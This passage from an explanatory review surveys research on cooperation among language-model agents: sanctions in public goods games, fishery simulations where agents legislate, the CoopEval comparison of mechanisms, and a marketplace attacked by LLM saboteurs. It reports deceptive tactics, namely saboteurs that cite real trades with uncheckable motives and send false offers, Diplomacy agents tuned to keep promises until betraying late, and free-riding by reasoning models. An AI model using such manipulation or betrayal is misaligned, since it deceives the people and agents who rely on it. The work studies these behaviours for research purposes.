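Players paid to fine each other, although the theory predicted they would not. They did it more when the fee was low and when the fine was large compared with the fee. Most fines hit people who had overused the pool, but some players who had been fined retaliated against the most restrained members, suspecting that those members had fined them. When players could not talk, they spent so much on punishment that it cancelled out the group's gains from better behaviour.

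Talk worked better than fines, although nobody enforced the agreements and players learned only the group's total investment, not who had broken a promise. They scolded the unknown culprit at the next meeting, which was often enough to keep players to the agreement. Players broke their agreements in 13% of cases with 25 tokens and in 5% with 10. With 10 tokens, talking brought the group close to the maximum. The groups that could fine each other also saw individual investments, so the comparison between talk and fines is not perfectly controlled.

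The best results came from groups that chose their own fines. Four of the six groups reached an agreement, and their members broke it only 4% of the time. Groups able to agree may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the gap between 93% and 56% probably overstates the effect of the rules. Everyone in this experiment had also played before.

Later studies had similar results. A team that included Ostrom ran an experiment in which people steered avatars around a screen to collect tokens from a shared resource. Communication worked better than penalties, according to the press report *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) worked with forest users in Colombian villages. Participants in five villages could talk, while those in five others faced an imposed limit on harvesting, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection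 each round. Participants under the limit harvested more than those who could talk. A weakly enforced outside rule can therefore work less well than letting people talk without a rule.

Ostrom also notes that her players punished defectors and then went on cooperating. They did not use grim trigger, the threat of permanent defection that many theoretical models rely on.

Ostrom compared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. No specific rule explained the difference, but the long-lasting systems shared some broader features, which she called design principles. Researchers who work with AI agents mainly use three of them:

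- Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
- The people who monitor behaviour are users of the resource or answer to its users.
- Sanctions start small and increase if someone keeps breaking the rules.

The remaining principles include clear boundaries around the resource and its users, rules that suit local conditions, and easy ways to settle disputes. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed over 100 studies and found that about two thirds supported the principles. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's work adds that insiders monitor and enforce rules better than outsiders do. This may not hold for AI agents, because an outside program can check every move with almost no effort. Villagers also care what their neighbours think of them, and it is unclear whether language models behave as if they do.

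### Language models that can choose sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether language models would choose to join a group with sanctions and give up some of their own payoff to use them. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds without exchanging messages. In every round, each agent joined a group with sanctions or a group without them and contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pool. The program multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

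Each agent ends a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. If all seven agents join the same group, a contributor gets back 0.23 of each token contributed, so an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. The other six could deter this by spending one punishment token each, for a total fine of 18. The program shuffled the agents' labels every round, so agents could punish a low contribution immediately but could not build a reputation or recognize a particular free-rider in the next round.

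The design follows an experiment with people by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), whose results are in the first row of the table. A free-rider here is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows show reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose sanctions (%) | Free-riders (%) | Tokens per round |
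|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9 (final rounds) | Near 0 (final rounds) | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 43.7 |
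| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 39.8 |

All the reasoning models contributed less than any of the non-reasoning models, but they did not all free-ride. Over time, the o1-mini agents tended to contribute nothing and leave the group that had sanctions. One explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly contributed a fixed 10 or so tokens, whatever the other agents did. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort are based on a single run each, so the clearest evidence of free-riding comes from o1-mini, a small model from 2024.

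The prompts also did not give the agents a goal. Models that contributed nothing may have interpreted the task as earning as much as possible, while models that contributed more may have interpreted it as teamwork. The experiment therefore shows how these models behave by default, which may differ from how they would behave if a user told them to maximise profit.

Human participants punished more than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1, whereas every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. This affected earnings, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment token destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. GPT-4o earned the most, although three other models contributed more. GPT-4o-mini contributed nearly 15 tokens on average, yet earned little more than it would have if nobody had contributed. At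 high effort, o3-mini earned even less than that no-contribution level, which can happen in this game only if punishment destroys more than contributions create.

Sanctions may have mattered less to cooperation than the models' choice of groups suggests. GPT-4o-mini chose the group without sanctions about 41% of the time and never free-rode there either, so its contributions did not depend on fear of fines. O3-mini at medium effort always chose sanctions but still contributed only about half its tokens. The program enforced every fine, but the willingness to contribute seems to have come largely from the models themselves. Running the same models with no sanctions available would show how much the sanctions added.

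### Norms that the agents vote on

The agents in this game knew exactly how contributions turned into payoffs, whereas people often have to learn this from experience. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated a fishery whose agents do not see the payoff formulas. Each agent chooses how hard to fish, sees what it catches, and uses up a fixed amount to stay alive. The fish regrow between rounds, fastest when the lake is half full.

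The agents then influence each other in three ways. They can pay to punish another agent. They see how some of the others behaved and how well those agents did, so they can imitate the successful ones. Finally, each agent proposes a rule in ordinary language, and they all vote without discussion. The program adds the winning rule to every agent's instructions for the next round.

Each agent starts with a short belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". A run lasts 50 rounds unless the fish run out or an agent starves first. Gupta and colleagues switched voting and imitation on and off to see which kept runs from ending early. They used the models DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with ten runs per setup.

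| What the agents had | Average survival (rounds) |
|---|---|
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Voting and imitation | About 23 |
| Imitation only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

Gupta and colleagues do not state the second figure, but it follows from their average of 20.98 rounds across all four setups. Voting on a shared rule helped more than imitation, and adding imitation to voting seems to have done some harm. Imitation is risky because the agent that catches the most fish looks the most successful until the fish run out. Voting alone worked especially well in groups that started with selfish beliefs. Those groups lasted 38.2 rounds on average.

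Models differed widely around this average. With voting only, GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two averaged 32.3. GPT-4o needed both voting and imitation to do well. When the fish regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often survived all 50 rounds because it adjusted its rules as the stock changed, and it cautiously raised the recommended effort late in the game. GPT-4o kept its targets almost unchanged and lasted about 30 rounds. Some smaller models did better with selfish starting beliefs, because the altruistic groups caught too little and starved. A useful norm therefore has to set the right amount of fishing as well as encourage restraint.

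The agents enforced these norms themselves. They judged who had broken the rule and decided whether to pay for punishment, while the program only deducted the penalty. An adopted rule was in effect a short public agreement that every agent saw before acting, so voting was more like a structured form of talk than a law.

The role of punishment remains uncertain. Gupta and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed faster after they disabled punishment, but this test used simple agents that followed fixed formulas. Their comparison with language models varied only voting and imitation, not punishment. They cite Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions, although the penalty in their model has a fixed size. Nobody told the agents which norm to adopt, but the researchers chose the starting beliefs and the voting procedure, so they partly shaped the norms that emerged.

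### Laws that run as code

In GovSim-SelfGovern, the program does enforce what the agents decide. This version of the GovSim fishery comes from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026). Five copies of a model share the lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 tons of fish per round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if those are not enough, it starves and leaves the game for good. A round goes as follows:

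1. Each agent decides how much to catch.
2. The agents discuss the situation in ordinary language.
3. Each agent may propose one law, written as a short Python program. A checker runs the law on a copy of the game and reports any errors, which the author gets up to two chances to fix.
4. The agents see who proposed each valid law, a one-sentence summary and a list of its immediate effects. They then vote, and a majority is enough to pass it.
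5. The program applies every law that has passed in each later round, until the agents repeal or amend it.

This gives agents considerable power over each other. A law can cap an agent's catch, confiscate anything above the cap, move savings between agents or into a common treasury, and permanently remove an agent from the group. The checker rejects laws that create resources from nothing, overdraw the treasury, remove the last remaining agent, or set a cap that would leave an agent with too little to live on. But it allows removal without an offence, so a majority can expel a member even though it cannot starve one by restricting its catch.

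Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in three versions of the lake. The comparison groups could talk but not make laws. Each model played each version five times, giving 40 runs per cell. The table's last two columns show how often a group completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round (the five agents need 35) | Talk only (%) | Talk and laws (%) |
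|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5 | 75.0 |
| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 28 | 0 | 2.5 |

The evidence that laws help is encouraging but not firm. In the abundant lake, they raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points, from 21 successful runs to 30. The difference is statistically significant by itself ($p = 0.035$), but not after correcting for the six comparisons that Rehm made ($p = 0.211$). It also varies between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, which accounts for a large part of the gain. Four other models also improved, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one.

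#### What the software contributes

Once a cap has passed, the program confiscates any excess, so agents don't need restraint to obey it. They still need some restraint to vote for it. Agents voted for caps fairly often. Across the three lakes, caps made up 46.6% of proposals, and 35.4% of them passed. In the abundant lake, a cap can leave everyone with enough to eat, so a selfish agent has a good reason to support one that also binds the others.

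It is harder to say whether enforcement caused the improvement. The groups with laws overfished in about as many rounds as the groups without them (19.8% against 20.8%), though the laws may have made overfishing less severe. Writing a precise law may also have helped agents work out a safe catch, as discussion did in the original GovSim. Runs in which agents passed laws that nobody enforced would help to separate these explanations. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that voting on a rule might help some models even without enforcement.

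#### Why laws fail under scarcity

When the sustainable catch falls to 28 tons, the lake can feed only four agents, so the group must save enough to feed the fifth, remove an agent or let one starve. The agents proposed removals but rarely passed them. With fatal scarcity, they voted on 118 laws whose listed effects named the agents to be removed. Of these, 91 tried to expel two or more agents at once, often including the law's author, and only one of the 91 passed. The agents facing removal supported these laws 6% of the time, and the agents who would have stayed supported them only 18%.

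The law that did pass removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. That run was the only one of the 40 in which nobody starved. The run is a success by Rehm's measure, which does not count expulsion as starvation and so is a poor guide to how many agents are left at the end.

To find out why voters refused, Rehm took one law from an earlier run and changed only when it would remove somebody. Voters approved the law 8.3% of the time when the removal was immediate and the ballot named the agent. They approved it 54.7% of the time when the removal would happen in a later crisis and the ballot therefore listed no victim. In a follow-up test where the removal was immediate but the ballot left out the agent's name, approval was only 15.0%, so the delay mattered more than the missing name.

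Two thirds of voters mentioned the removal in their own explanations, and 80% did when they saw the full code, so they had not simply overlooked what the delayed law would do. An accurate list of a law's immediate effects can thus leave out its most important effect, even if voters know about it. A human overseer who reads only such lists might not learn of an expulsion until it happens.

Rehm then tried three ways to help groups facing fatal scarcity:

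| Change | Runs without starvation (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 15.0 |
| Models reason at length first | 27.5 |
| Treasury starts with 100 tons | 27.5 |

When one agent could legislate alone, no vote was needed, but that agent passed fewer laws than a majority did, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Extended reasoning and the treasury both had a clear effect. All eleven successful groups that used extended reasoning had removed members, while ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury kept all five. The treasury's 100 tons was enough to cover the shortfall of 7 tons per round for the whole game, but the agents still had to pass a law to distribute the food.

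Reasoning therefore helped in the failing fishery, whereas in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reasoning models contributed less than the others. The two results are compatible, because an agent that thinks carefully about its own payoff finds that contributing loses tokens in the public goods game, but that everyone may starve in the fishery unless the group acts. Rehm also switched reasoning on and off within the same models, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared different models, which may differ in other ways too.

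#### How stable is restraint?

The agents' willingness to make sacrifices depended heavily on their instructions. In a separate test, Rehm asked models to vote on a fixed law that would remove either them or another agent. Under fatal scarcity, 34% accepted their own removal without further instructions. Adding a sentence about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, while adding one that told them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Agents that work for competing users are more likely to be told to act in their own interest, so the 91% figure is a poor guide to their behavior.

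Agents also became more reluctant to expel others when Rehm told them that a removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. Their approval for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points when they learned that the removed agent would not survive. Prior warnings are close to Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions, but in this test the requirement was only an instruction in a prompt. A designer could instead build it into the checker, so that no majority could expel a member who had not broken a rule, whatever instructions the voters had received.

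## Which method works best when all are tested on the same agents?

The experiments described so far used different games, models and prompts, so we cannot rank the methods by comparing their results. Tewolde and colleagues designed CoopEval to allow a ranking by keeping the games and models fixed and changing only the mechanism.

### How CoopEval works

Three of its four games are the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the three-player public goods game, with the payoffs given earlier. The fourth is the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets 2 points more than that number, and the other gets 2 points less than it. If both name 5, each gets 5 points, but a player who names 4 against a 5 gets 6. If each player expects the other to name 4, naming 3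 gets 5 points, and the undercutting continues until both name 2 and get 2 points each.

Six models played these games: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own total points. They ran every combination of models, including copies of the same model, three times in each game, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

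Under repetition, an agent keeps the same partner, sees the last three rounds, and knows there is an 80% chance of another round. Under reputation, it meets a random new partner every round. In the simpler version, it sees that partner's last few rounds. In the fuller version, it also sees how the partner's previous partners had acted in their earlier rounds, and how those agents' own partners had acted. To reduce the role of luck, the researchers always ran 15 rounds and weighted each round by the chance of reaching it.

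CoopEval has the agents design the terms of mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposes a mediator by listing the action the mediator should take if one player delegates to it, if two do, and so on. To propose a contract, an agent assigns each action a whole-number payment, which anyone who plays that action either receives from the others or pays to them. The agents then approve as many proposals as they like, and the one with the most approvals wins. A contract takes effect only if every agent signs it.

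### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a single theorem for all four methods. Let $s^*$ be a Nash equilibrium of the original game and $a$ a combination of actions that every player prefers to it:

$$u_i(a) > u_i(s^*) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

Each method then has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the players get the payoffs of $a$. In a social dilemma, everyone defects in $s^*$ and cooperates in $a$. For repetition and reputation, this equilibrium also requires a high enough chance of another round.

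The proof uses a version of grim trigger for every method. With a mediator, for example, each agent approves only one design and delegates only to it. That design plays $a$ if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays the delegating agents' part of $s^*$. An agent that does not delegate then gets no more than it would under $s^*$. But the theorem does not exclude bad equilibria. Agents that always defect and refuse any contract are also in equilibrium under every method.

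For reputation, the full theorem requires the fuller records, with no limit on how far back they go, because an agent has to work out whether a past defection was cheating or a justified punishment. With shorter or simpler records, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that agents would not want to carry out.

The incentives in the experiment are strong enough for this weaker result. A defector faces at least three rounds of punishment, which count as about 1.95 rounds after discounting (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512). In the prisoner's dilemma, it gains 1 point and loses about 1.95. In the trust game, the recipient gains 10 points by keeping the returns and loses 6 in each punished round, or about 11.7 in total, which is a much thinner margin relative to the gain. The margin is widest in the traveller's dilemma, where a defector gains 1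 point and loses about 5.9.

### The ranking

The scores below run from 0, the payoff if everyone defects, to 1, the payoff if everyone cooperates. The averages are from Tewolde and colleagues, and the other columns are their payoffs for each game, converted to the same scale.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
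| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, simpler records | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Every method produced better results than the games alone, where all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Contracts performed best on average, but almost all of their lead over mediators came from the public goods game. The two methods performed about equally well in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition beat both in the trust game. These results therefore give a designer whose agents interact in pairs little reason to prefer contracts to a mediator.

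Repetition also did best in the trust game, where the theoretical margin was smallest, and did poorly in the traveller's dilemma, where it was largest. The models apparently did not cooperate in proportion to how much they stood to lose. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, even with a fixed partner, which makes it hard for cooperation to start.

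### What happens when users switch to better models

The averages assume that all six models are equally common. In a real market, users would drop the models that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies spread if they do better than the rest. If $x_i$ is model $i$'s share of the population and $f_i$ its average payoff against the current mix, its next share is

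$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\, e^{0.1 f_i}}{\sum_j x_j\, e^{0.1 f_j}}.$$

The simulation starts with equal shares for all models and runs for 1,000 steps. If one model earns 1 point more per game than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10.5% at each step.

Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because GPT-4o, the only model that cooperated much, died out. The average rose to 0.99 with repetition, and to 1.00 with mediators and with contracts. The researchers could not run the simulation for reputation, because agents under that mechanism do not play in the fixed match-ups needed to calculate payoffs.

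The scores in this simulation rise because models that cooperate with each other replace those that don't, not because any model learns. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen did second best in the initial population but finished second worst once the mix of opponents had changed. The outcome can also depend on the starting mix. In a repeated game, a lone cooperator does badly among agents that always defect, so a population that began with mostly defectors might have moved towards defection instead.

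### Differences between models

The two Gemini versions did best overall, with Claude and GPT-5.2 close behind. Reasoning made little difference to Gemini's results, and the models without reasoning defected in the bare games just as the reasoning models did. This complicates the earlier finding by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that reasoning models were the ones that free-rode.

GPT-4o did worst by a wide margin. With a mediator it scored 0.24, compared with 0.76 or more for Claude, GPT-5.2 and both Geminis. In some responses it correctly identified the dominant action but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Qwen also often failed to delegate, but scored 0.58.

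Contracts can raise a model's score above 1 because they move payoff from one agent to another. Gemini without reasoning reached 1.14, while Claude got 0.56. Claude's low score comes mainly from the public goods game, where it averaged 0.85 units, less than the 1 unit it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78 in the same games, more than the 1.5 it would have had under full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, but its average varied too much between runs for three repetitions to show how large the problem is.

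The researchers also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that models gave for their choices. Under every mechanism, the most common reasons were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy, and concern for the group's welfare was rare. The mechanisms are meant to make cooperation serve each agent's own interest, and the models seem to have cooperated for that reason.

### Why reputation did badly

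Under the reputation method, models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected. They cited uncertainty about the other player's intentions in 58% of their explanations, far more than under any other method, and hardly ever mentioned reciprocity.

The fuller records that the theorem requires produce a long nested list of who did what to whom. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that methods differ in how easily an agent can see what has changed and use it to make a decision. An agent can read the new payoffs directly from a contract, but it has to interpret a history. He adds that CoopEval gave the agents no way to agree on a norm for judging a record, so a different reputation system might do better.

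The evidence against fuller records is weaker than it looks from the averages. Nearly two thirds of the gap between fuller and simpler records comes from the trust game. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, fuller records did slightly better than simpler ones when agents saw only two rounds of history, and also when the chance of another round was 90%. Shorter histories tended to help with both kinds of record. A lower chance of another round also tended to help, although in theory it should make cooperation less attractive.

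Another experiment suggests that agents respond to the content of the record rather than its length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven open models play repeated social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80. When they replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, cooperation largely recovered. In a long history, a single defection and the retaliation that follows it stay visible for longer.

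These agents always kept the same partner, so the experiment does not test reputation directly. CoopEval's histories were also far shorter, and changing their length made little difference under repetition. But in 10 combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above at every history length, so a long record does not always reduce cooperation.

### How good were the agents' own designs?

Most models could design a workable mechanism. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, mostly because of poor designs from GPT-4o, from Qwen in the traveller's dilemma, and from GPT-5.2 in the public goods game. One mediator in the paper's sample prompts fails because it cooperates for any player who delegates, even if the other player doesn't, so the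 other player can earn 3 points by defecting.

Of the proposed contracts, 94% made cooperation weakly dominant in the public goods game and 81% did in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, perhaps because its two players have different roles. Claude's contracts worked 83% of the time in that game, while the other models' contracts worked only 50–67% of the time.

The vote made up for much of this, since a group needs only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70–90% of the time, and agents signed the winning contract even more often. They used mediators less reliably, because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning one. This is the main reason contracts did better than mediators in the mixed population but not after the weaker models had disappeared.

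### What the ranking leaves open

CoopEval runs each combination only three times, which is enough to compare averages but provides little evidence about any one match-up. Its games are small, the prompts state every payoff exactly, and a program runs the mediators and enforces the contracts without error or expense. Tewolde stresses that CoopEval compares particular implementations, so its results don't show how well reputation or contracts work in general.

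CoopEval also leaves out free talk, since in theory talk cannot resolve a one-shot dilemma. But talk could have been combined with repetition, where it has helped both people and language models. CoopEval's agents communicate only proposals and votes. According to Tewolde, work is under way on how the methods perform under different communication rules and against deceptive agents.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) has since added another method, which is to tell agents how similar they are to their partner on a scale from 0 to 100%. It draws on the argument that near-copies should expect to make the same choice. Suppose both players are defecting, and A expects B to follow with probability $b$ if A switches to cooperation. Switching gives A $2b$ points on average, compared with 1 for continuing to defect, so switching is better for A when $b$ is above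 one half.

Six of the nine models tested behaved roughly like this in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but not at all at 100%. Without a similarity score, all the models except GPT-4o defected, so CoopEval's baseline result holds for newer models too.

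Kundu and colleagues place similarity scores among the three best methods tested so far. However, agents may trust a meaningless score. Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores, so whoever supplies the score could get an agent to cooperate with a partner that will exploit it.

### A marketplace where agents can always talk

Ng and Shen's marketplace simulation, published in July 2026, tests what formal rules add when agents can always send free messages. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods and need the other two. An agent loses 1 point for each unit it produces and earns 3 for each unit of a needed good it consumes. If it makes two units, swaps them for one unit of each good it needs and consumes both, it therefore earns 4 points. Agents can accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Stocks shrink by 20% every round, so agents have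 to keep trading.

Each agent can trade and exchange private messages with 7–9 neighbours, and broadcast messages to everyone. The prompt describes it as self-interested, with no obligation to cooperate. It sees how often each past partner has defected. After round 50, the researchers added four "trolls", which are programs that always defect. They added four more after round 100 and eight after round 150. By the end, 16 of the 34 agents were trolls.

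The table shows what the honest agents earned on average.

| Added to free talk | How it works | Rounds 1–50 (no trolls) | Rounds 151–200 (16 trolls) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Guarantees a trade if both sides delegate it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents can drop neighbours and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program fines and suspends agents for bad conduct | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
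| Nothing | – | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent in breach pays its victim 6 points | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation score | Everyone sees a score for every agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Filing costs 1 point; a guilty agent pays 5 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions | Spending 1 point takes 3 from another agent | 189 | 160 | 685 |

In the market with talk alone, honest agents' earnings fell by only 11% even when nearly half the agents were trolls, and four of the seven additions did worse than adding nothing. These results do not show that talk was responsible, because Ng and Shen ran no market without messages. The agents also had fixed neighbours and a record of past dealings, which is enough for them to avoid cheats without talking.

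The mediator did best from the start. Agents used it for 57.8% of trades, and delegating took a single action and was free. However, the mediation prompt described it as "your strongest tool against defection", which may explain part of its popularity. Earnings under the mediator also rose as trolls arrived. Trolls only take goods, so the rise may reflect agents learning to trade better over time. Checking this would require a run without trolls.

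Contracts were the best method in CoopEval, but here they did worse than talk alone. CoopEval's agents agree on one contract and then play under it, while these traders had to propose, review and sign a new one for each deal. Of 4,817 contracts, partners rejected 723 and let 725 expire, and traders breached about a fifth of those that came due. Traders completed 2,717 trades with contracts, 8,330 with the mediator and 12,563 with talk alone. Contracts may therefore suit an ongoing relationship better than many small, separate deals.

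The reputation score was designed in a way that made it fall too slowly when an agent cheated. Every agent started at 1, and after each trade its new score was 90% of the old one, plus 0.1 if it had traded honestly. A troll that cheated its first five partners still had a score of 0.59.

The poor results for sanctions are harder to explain. Even before the first troll arrived, the market with sanctions earned about 40% less than the one with talk alone. Ng and Shen argue that agents left punishment to others, but if nobody had punished anyone, the two markets should have earned about the same. Perhaps agents did punish each other and destroyed value in the process, as some models did in the public goods game with sanctions.

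The choice between methods also depends on how earnings are distributed. The mediator produced the highest earnings but spread them less evenly than the regulator. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, was 0.221 in the mediator's market and 0.068 in the regulator's.

#### Attacking the mediator

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple trolls with saboteurs that could talk. The saboteurs also ran on DeepSeek-V3 and were prompted to reduce the honest agents' earnings. The researchers revised this prompt five times. The saboteurs always defected, so the prompt controlled only their messages and their part in designing and choosing the mediator.

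Generic lies did little harm, because agents could check them against the public record of trades. In the most damaging attack, saboteurs cited a real trade and added a motive that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else. They also flooded honest agents with attractive but false offers. Over 150 rounds, they sent 1,099 divisive messages and 766 false offers. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% in the first 50 rounds of the attack, and honest agents' total earnings fell by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350.

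Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken mediation but not destroy it. The market did survive, but every figure comes from a single run, and the first version of the attack raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. They suggest that those saboteurs gave the market more trading partners. The rise could equally be due to chance, and if so, the 13.3% loss could be too. Ng and Shen also define a robust mechanism as one that keeps earnings positive and compares well with talk alone under the same attack. They attacked only the market with a mediator, so we don't know whether a market with talk alone would have lost more or less.

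## How can one agent use open talk to manipulate the others?

The saboteurs in Ng and Shen's marketplace made offers they never meant to honour and spread claims about other traders that nobody could check. Both are forms of manipulation, which means changing another agent's behaviour by deceiving it or by exploiting a weakness in how it decides. A manipulator can make false promises, give false information, or use persuasion that exploits how the target decides rather than appealing to its interests, such as repeating a frightening message until the target gives in.

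These methods need different defences. Other agents can check a promise against what the speaker later does, but they need a source other than the speaker to check a factual claim. Persuasion may contain no false statement to check.

### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Researchers have used the board game Diplomacy to study negotiation since the 1980s. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and each tries to control most of the map's supply centres. A unit is stronger when other units support it, including other players' units, so players need allies. They negotiate before each round, then all move at once, and the rules allow them to break their promises.

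Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, started with agents that had learned to play without talking, and gave them two ways to make agreements about the next turn. In one, a pair of players could agree on peace, meaning that neither would attack the other's units or supply centres. In the other, players proposed exact moves for both sides, and a deal was made if both picked the same proposal. The agents judged each deal by simulating the next turn with it and without it. They looked for deals that maximise

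$$(u_i - d_i)(u_j - d_j),$$

where $u$ is a player's chance of winning with the deal and $d$ its chance without one. This formula, the Nash bargaining solution, favours balanced deals. A deal that adds 4 percentage points to each player's chances (a product of 16) beats one that adds 7 and 2 (a product of 14), although the second adds more in total.

When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not. With peace agreements alone, they won up to 56% more often.

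Some agents were then allowed to break their agreements. The more sophisticated type assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and chose its own best action on that assumption, even if that action broke the agreement. These agents won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents refused to negotiate for the rest of the game with anyone who had broken an agreement with them. This reduced the cheats' advantage, and removed it in some mixes of agents. Other agents went further and punished the cheat by choosing moves that maximise $V_i - \alpha V_j$, where $V_i$ is the agent's own estimated chance of winning and $V_j$ is the cheat's. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering the cheat's chance by one percentage point counts as much as raising the punisher's own by the same amount. When punishers outnumbered cheats,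 the cheats won much less often than the punishers.

#### Why late betrayal survived

These cheats broke agreements whenever they saw even a slight advantage, so they were punished early. The researchers therefore built one that kept every agreement until the immediate gain from betrayal rose above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate fell below another. They tuned both thresholds so that it won as often as possible against six punishers.

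The tuned agent kept 99.8% of its peace agreements and 99.7% of its agreements on exact moves. In the few games where it broke one, it did so on average at turn 82 of 101 with peace agreements and turn 93 of 110 with exact moves. It won just over half of those games, partly because it chose moments when it was already strong. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than the punishers in the peace version and 1.0% more often in the exact-moves version.

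Betrayal still worked late in the game because the other agents had few turns left in which to retaliate and were too weak to do much with them. Checking the agent's record of honesty would not have helped them, since it was almost perfect until the betrayal. Kramár and colleagues suggest, but did not test, playing several games against the same opponents, so that a betrayal at the end of one has consequences in the next.

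Punishment was also not fully stable, because it lowers the punisher's own chances of winning. Kramár and colleagues describe a population of punishers as only near an equilibrium.

Broken promises were unusually easy to recognise in the experiment because every agreement had one exact meaning and each agent could see afterwards whether its partner had complied. By contrast, an agent that negotiates in ordinary language can promise to "help where possible" and argue later about what it meant.

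### Did Cicero deceive its partners?

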